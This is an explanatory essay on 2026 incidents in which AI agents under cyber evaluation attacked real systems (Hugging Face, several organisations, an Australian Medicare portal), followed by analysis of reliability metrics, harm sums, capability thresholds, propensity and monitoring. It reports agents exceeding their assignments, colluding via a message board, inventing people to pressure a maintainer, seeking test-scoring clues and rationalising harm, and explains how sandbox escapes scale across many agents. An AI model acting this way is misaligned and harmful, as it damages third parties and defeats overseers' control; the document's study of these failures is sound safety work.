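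This weakens the argument that bungled attempts warn people in time. The agents set off an alert in June and crashed a server in July. OpenAI's staff saw both events and repaired the flaws they found. But the incident responders didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

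Taking away the agents' access worked at Hugging Face once the company noticed the intrusion, but many of the agents had already stopped by then. A large share of the runs, including those of the most important organisers, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down. After Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some reported that their passwords no longer worked, and others waited for the service to come back. The agents' own mistakes don't seem to have ended the attack.

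### What the agents did badly

The agents that caused the trouble were mostly ones that had got stuck on their assigned tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of these are probably impossible, because the flaw that the agent is supposed to use doesn't allow a break-in. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

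Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also misunderstood the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers and could have scored full marks by submitting them, but they wrongly believed that a judge would check their method.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scoring. By 13 July they were still looking for a general way to pass the test. Some had crashed their own machines, and others had come into conflict over shared tools. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a Hugging Face worker, but the company's system refused its requests for wider access.

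The agents did badly at what they set out to do, but they still got into a real company's systems, because that part of the plan needed skills they were good at.

Failure also did less harm to the group than to a single agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something that would help the others. Once one agent discovered a way in, hundreds could soon use it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 22,000, and a single success can let out the rest if they can communicate.

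### When the barrier is only an instruction

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

In all four incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents therefore don't test whether a sandbox can contain an agent. The relevant access was to the victims' own systems, and in the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude gained it by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30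 July had noticed the intrusion.

The models differed in what they took their targets to be:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that it was attacking a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website and the name matched that of the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to get into the company's database.
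- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it realised its mistake and stopped the attack.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

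In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, it withdrew the claim about Claude's beliefs because it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of them.

The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance in the original incident, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

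Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows how persistence can make up for failure. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found an email service that worked without a phone number. Each refusal withheld access in a small way, but together they only slowed the model down.

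### When a person has to agree

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its tests in July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, so the model went beyond its assignment in about a fifth of its runs.

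The agents lacked permission to change other people's software. In the most serious attempt, an agent targeted open-source software whose human maintainers have to approve each change. It wrote a harmful change, researched the maintainers, and invented several people to press one of them for approval, but the maintainer refused.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from these attempts, and its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert that revealed them. Withholding access worked better here than in any of the other incidents, but it depended on a barrier that hacking skill alone couldn't remove, since the agent had to persuade a person and wasn't persuasive enough. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Such a barrier might fail if the agent were more persuasive or the maintainer busier.

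In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond its assignment as the only way to solve the task. But agents also went beyond their assignments in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

### When the task isn't hacking

All the agents in these incidents were doing hacking exercises, so their hacking is perhaps unsurprising. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack.

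An incident in Australia makes it harder to be confident of this for agents in general. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was doing health research at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The website is public, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government says the agent also opened non-public files. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agent did this without an account or a password and reached four government systems in all.

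The harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But nobody stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when it reviewed its earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox.

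OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that turned to hacking because it couldn't do an ordinary office task. On 8 May, during training, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files from several web links, which it couldn't open without internet access. After a long search for another solution, it tried to break into the package server to get online. The attempt failed, but other agents got onto the internet through the same server by 26 May.

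### Missing safeguards, many agents and ordinary mistakes

These incidents were more likely to happen because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off the software that normally blocks dangerous cyber activity. They wanted to measure what the models could do without it. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

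In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its assignment. Even that reduction may not be enough for a very large group of agents. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, about seven still would. The real number could be lower, because many of the 700 joined only after others had found a way in. These safeguards also don't help against a criminal who runs an open model without them.

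A single agent was enough when the connection was open and the target was poorly protected. Each of Anthropic's runs involved one Claude model working alone for between 10 and 34 hours. Having many agents did help at Hugging Face, where they shared passwords and discoveries.

Ordinary security mistakes helped the agents in most of these cases. Hugging Face users had left their passwords exposed, and OpenAI had given many agents the same password for its package server. The organisations that Claude broke into also had basic weaknesses. Better security would have removed some of the easiest routes, and the NCSC found the same for AI-driven attacks by criminals. But it might not have been enough to contain OpenAI's agents, which also used zero-days.

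The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because most of those agents may never have had a way out or a reason to look for one. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with a task that had no permitted solution, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

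Withholding access still stops agents that can't hack and slows down those that can. At Hugging Face, limits on what each worker could do held back at least one agent that had already broken in. But an organisation can't assume that an agent without a password will stay out of a system, because OpenAI's barriers failed even against agents that couldn't do their assigned tasks.

### Did poor judgement limit the harm?

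The agents at Hugging Face did less damage than they could have. They had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems, but spent much of their time looking for clues about a test. One organiser pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the ExploitGym targets, and seemed to give up when other agents found no connection. A criminal with the same access might have demanded a ransom or stolen as much customer data as possible.

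However, the damage was limited mostly because the agents had narrow aims. Their poor judgement was a large part of why they attacked at all. If they had recognised that their tasks were impossible and reported this, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Submitting the answers they had worked out would still have been cheating, but it would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

Anthropic's experiments also suggest that misjudgement contributed to the harm. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 hints that nobody had authorised its attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real.

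Better understanding would not always have stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. They thought joining would help the group, and they were inclined to help other agents. Mythos 5 also often continued after acknowledging that it might do real harm.

Newer models provide some evidence that developers can improve this behaviour without making agents worse at hacking. Mythos 5.1 writes working exploits slightly more often than Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's simulation it took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% figure may not apply to real systems, because Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

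## What should be measured instead of average reliability?

An agent can do harm by failing at legitimate work or by succeeding at an attack. Estimating how dangerous it is therefore takes two sums:

harm from accidents = Σ (uses × failure rate × severity of a failure)

deliberate harm = Σ (attempts × success rate × severity of a success)

Σ means the sum over every kind of task. Accidents happen during ordinary tasks, such as paying invoices. Deliberate harm comes from harmful tasks, such as breaking into a server, whether a criminal directs the agent or it acts without being asked.

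A more reliable agent causes less accidental harm because it fails less often, but more deliberate harm because it succeeds more often at harmful tasks. An average over ordinary and harmful tasks rises in either case, so a rise doesn't show whether the agent has become safer. Subtracting the harmful tasks from the average wouldn't solve this, because how much each task should count depends on how often people try it and how much damage results, and success rates include neither.

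Three hypothetical agents each do 10,000 office jobs, and a failed job costs $50 on average. Criminals also use each agent to try to write exploits, spending $20,000 per agent at $20 a run, and every working exploit leads to $10,000 of damage.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Exploit attempts that succeed | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Expected cost per exploit | no successes | $400 | $40 |
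| Harm from accidents | $50,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Deliberate harm | $0 | $500,000 | $5 million |

On a test with 99 office tasks and one exploit task, A would average about 89%, B 40% and C 90%. A's average makes it look much more capable than B, but a criminal can do nothing with A and can get 50 exploits from B. A and C have almost the same average, yet C does about a hundred times as much harm.

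C is also better than B at everything. Replacing B with C would save $250,000 in accidents but give criminals another 450 exploits. The replacement makes things worse overall if each exploit causes more than about $556 in damage.

How often people use an agent can also depend on its reliability. If people trusted B with only 1,000 office jobs, its accidents would cost $30,000, less than A's, though their caution would not affect the criminals.

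The two sums can affect each other. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly because they were stuck on their assigned tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against putting every route to catastrophe into one risk equation, because autonomous misbehaviour, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers may need different safeguards. The two sums work best for harms that happen often enough to count, because nobody has good figures for a catastrophe that has never happened.

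### Measuring accidents

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measures much of what the accident sum requires. Its twelve metrics test each of the four parts of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
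- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, called GAIA, had 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer service test. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

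Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked agents how confident they were after finishing. An AI judge checked whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy rose substantially but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

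Agents' confidence has become better calibrated, meaning it matches their success rate more closely, but they haven't consistently become better at telling which of their answers are wrong. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Accuracy and reliability can differ a great deal. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent with 27.6% accuracy has a higher reliability score (0.76) than another with 52.8% accuracy (0.73).

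GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the four newest models on the tracker, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a cyber range from the AI Security Institute, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April 2026. Someone who watched only the reliability scores would have missed that change.

The final version of the study also corrected two problems. The original consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, but under the revised formula an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in their own files or online, so the researchers blocked access to the answers. The gap between accuracy and reliability remained after both corrections.

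### Why severity needs its own score

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall reliability score because a small drop in safety would barely change the total. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, a fall in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025.

The overall score can hide differences in how often agents break rules. Two agents near the top of the tracker have similar accuracy (79.0% and 80.0%) and reliability scores (0.86 and 0.85), but one broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks and the other in about 1%.

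But the safety score is itself an average. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Leaking a customer database is usually far more than four times as bad as a minor slip. Anyone estimating harm from accidents should replace these weights with estimates of actual damage.

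The tests are also too small to detect very rare disasters. Five attempts at each of 26 customer service tasks make 130 runs. An agent with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true serious violation rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that the kind of failure would stop mattering only if agents almost never failed. For high-stakes work without human review, they put the required accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%, which would still leave between 1,000 and 10 failures in a million uses. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this level, though they acknowledge that they could be wrong.

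The study does not cover misuse or deliberate attacks on agents, and it uses "safety" to mean only the consequences of failure at legitimate work. Its scores could be misleading if applied to deliberate harm. For example, an agent that wrote a working exploit on every attempt would get a perfect score for consistent outcomes.

### Best and worst performance

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey argues that the right measure depends on whether one success is enough or one failure is too many. An agent's best performance matters most in mathematics, where a single correct proof solves a problem. A chatbot's worst performance matters more, because a single conversation that triggers a mental health crisis can have terrible consequences. Some jobs, such as driving, depend on both. A self-driving car can prevent accidents by perceiving more than a person does, but it also has to avoid mistakes that no person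 would make.

Coey argues that judging a very uneven AI by its worst performance is closer to incautious than cautious, because its worst skill reaches human level last. Suppose people score 50 on every skill, and an agent scores 50 at writing exploits and 20 at understanding clients. If both of the agent's scores rise by ten points a year, its worst skill will match people's after three years, when its exploit score will be 80. Someone who waited for the weakest skill to catch up would notice the danger three years late.

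For accidents, judging by the worst performance is still cautious, because people may give the agent the very job it does badly.

Safeguards should also be judged over repeated attempts, because they have to work every time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of tests that try to trick models into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a stricter test, which a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's attempts. OpenAI also has other safeguards, so an attacker who gets past the model's refusals may still fail.

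An agent's best performance is also an incomplete measure. With enough tests, some impressive success is likely, but it may have cost more than any attacker would pay. Expected cost per success estimates how much an attacker would have to spend, on average, to succeed once.

### Distance to harm

Even the price of a success doesn't show how much an agent changes what somebody can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring the "distance to harm". It compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's resources to a ladder, with skills, money, materials and access as the rungs. A state or an expert starts with more rungs than a novice does. The person reaches the gate when the outcome becomes feasible for them. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

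An AI model may supply some of what an attacker lacks. To measure this, evaluators specify the outcome, the attacker and what the attacker already has. They then identify which obstacle the model weakens, which human or physical steps remain, and how much faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden the attack becomes. They also check whether the same ability helps defenders.

These details provide information about parts of the deliberate-harm sum that a test score does not measure. The harmful outcome determines the severity, and the type of attacker helps evaluators estimate how many people might try. The remaining obstacles affect the chance that success in a test would lead to success in the real world.

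A recent biology experiment shows why it matters who uses a model. Researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of 5–6%. That rate was high enough because the researchers were experts with a laboratory and could test hundreds of designs. A novice without a laboratory couldn't have used the same designs, however good they were.

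The approach has no unit of distance, so evaluators can't add up the results or easily compare one kind of harm with another. It can also be expensive, because CSIS wants tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. RAND's first hacking study alone needed 157 people. But the approach tests more directly than the other measures whether a model has made a particular attack possible.

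| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate and severity for each task | How much damage will mistakes do in ordinary use? | Misuse |
| Chance of succeeding every time | Can people rely on the agent, or on a safeguard, without checking? | How bad a failure would be |
| Best result over many attempts | Can the agent do the harmful thing at all? | What a success costs |
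| Expected cost per success | Who can afford to use the agent for an attack? | Detection and severity |
| Full capability profile | Which skills need closer testing? | Who would use them, and for what |
| Propensity test | How often does the agent attempt harm unasked? | Whether it would succeed |
| Distance to harm | What can a particular attacker now do? | How many attackers will try |

### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

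AI companies already base many of their safety decisions on specific skills. They do this through capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous skill at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the forum has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum acknowledges that setting and testing these thresholds can be difficult.

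OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold covers finding zero-day exploits in many hardened systems and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. It sets no average or minimum success rate for either. Some reliability still matters indirectly, because an agent that constantly lost track of its work would struggle to complete a whole attack.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for proof, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

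By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence came from tests in which human experts supervised the model but could not give it research ideas. Gooding reports that Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so the model spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting with an ordinary user's access.

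These few successes are good evidence of capability, but there are too few to estimate reliably how often Astra would succeed. They also involve fewer targets than the "many" systems in OpenAI's definition, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its separate tests. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far to generalise. For a company deciding on safeguards, wrongly treating a borderline model as dangerous is probably less harmful than wrongly treating it as safe.

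### Where reliability still counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate compliance framework with two tiers. The lower tier is for models that help with known kinds of attack, and the higher tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods. In September, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, though the model was approaching the higher one. Its 98% success rate on the Firefox test wasn't enough to move it up, because Anthropic had not yet seen it develop new methods of attack.

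General reliability plays a larger part in some of Anthropic's other thresholds:

| Threshold | What triggers it | How reliability matters |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Little, if the help is good enough |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for rare experts | Frequent errors count against it |
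| AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, wide access and moderate skill at acting alone and covertly | People rely more on dependable agents |
| Automated research | The model could replace Anthropic's research staff, or AI research speeds up dramatically | Replacing staff requires dependable work |

The decision on new weapons comes closest to an argument from unreliability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short partly because it had weak ideas and poor strategic judgment, and partly because it was badly calibrated and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Experts who tested it found that some of its figures were guesses and some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

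Those mistakes offer less protection when the model's users are skilled. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors. The threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which would probably include such people. In an exercise on protecting a crop from disease, specialists and general biologists both had help from the model and from people skilled at using it, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams. The model's weak ideas and poor judgment are therefore better reasons for Anthropic's conclusion than errors that a competent team could catch.

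In the high-stakes threshold, reliability increases the risk. A company gives more access and responsibility to an agent that does good work, so the agent could do more damage if it acted against its instructions. It would need only moderate skill to cause that damage, because it would already have permission to reach important systems.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always have the same consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it didn't have adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

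### Thresholds in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a broader judgment about risk. Developers who sign it must assess serious risks before releasing a model in the EU, and may release it only if those risks are acceptable, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the international law firm CMS. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

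Developers still use capability levels to organise that judgment. One framework written in the code's terms, a copy of which is kept by METR (2025), covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it sets tiers based on what a model can do and describes the protections each tier requires. The tiers aren't based on average performance at office work, though unreliability could still affect whether the developer judges a risk acceptable.

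Laws may also need a simpler test to decide which companies they cover. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and meet a minimum for revenue or research spending. Computing power is easier to measure than hacking skill but is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

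### Combinations of moderate skills

A threshold for one skill can miss an agent that is fairly good at several. Suppose an attack requires hacking, persuasion and stealth, and that agent X succeeds at these 95%, 10% and 10% of the time, while agent Y succeeds at each 60% of the time. If success at each skill is independent, X completes the attack about 1% of the time and Y about 22%. A 90% threshold for hacking would flag X but not Y, even though Y is more dangerous when working alone.

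The threshold is more useful when a person can help the agent. If that person handles persuasion and stealth, succeeding at each 90% of the time, the attack would work 77% of the time with X and 49% with Y. Developers therefore need thresholds for individual skills to limit misuse, and tests of whole attacks to judge what an agent could do alone. OpenAI's condition about start-to-finish attacks covers combinations of hacking skills, but it might not reveal how well a model combines hacking with an unrelated skill.

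A model below the top threshold can also do real damage. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical", yet agents using it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had help from many other agents, most of which used a different model. A test of one agent working alone would have missed what the agents could do together.

### Propensity and defences

Capability thresholds also leave out how likely an agent is to misbehave. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none of them, even though Astra has the higher danger rating.

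An agent that attempts fewer unsanctioned actions can still do more harm if more of its attempts succeed. The number of attempts equals the number of opportunities multiplied by the agent's propensity to act on them. Suppose 1,000 agents get stuck on a task. If 56% attempt a break-in and 5% of those attempts succeed, there will be 28 break-ins. If the agents run on a more capable model, and only 12% attempt a break-in but half of those attempts succeed, there will be 60.

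Propensity is also harder to measure than capability, because it can change with a single instruction. Gooding reports that Astra attempted attacks outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the AI Security Institute's instructions didn't address internet use. The figure fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, although the model's skills hadn't changed.

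Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 41% to 51% of samples from trials by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore didn't treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how it would behave outside the tests. These problems are a reason to keep capability thresholds even for a model that behaves well in tests.

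A low rate of misbehaviour can still produce many incidents when millions of people use an agent. In a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, ten million similar tasks would produce about 6,300 flags. Some might be false alarms or involve no real damage, so developers would need to record the flags' severity as well as their number.

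The damage an agent can do also depends on defences. An exploit that works against an old browser may do little damage if nearly everyone has updated theirs. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to consider defenders when they set thresholds. The skills that help attackers can also help defenders. CSIS notes that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the attack in hours instead of days.

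A developer has to choose safeguards before it knows who will use a model or how well the targets will defend themselves. Some organisations will repair their software much more slowly than others. A capability threshold helps developers decide when to add safeguards, though it can't predict how much harm will follow. To estimate the harm, developers need information about attempts, defences and damage, and they can update the estimate as they learn more after release.
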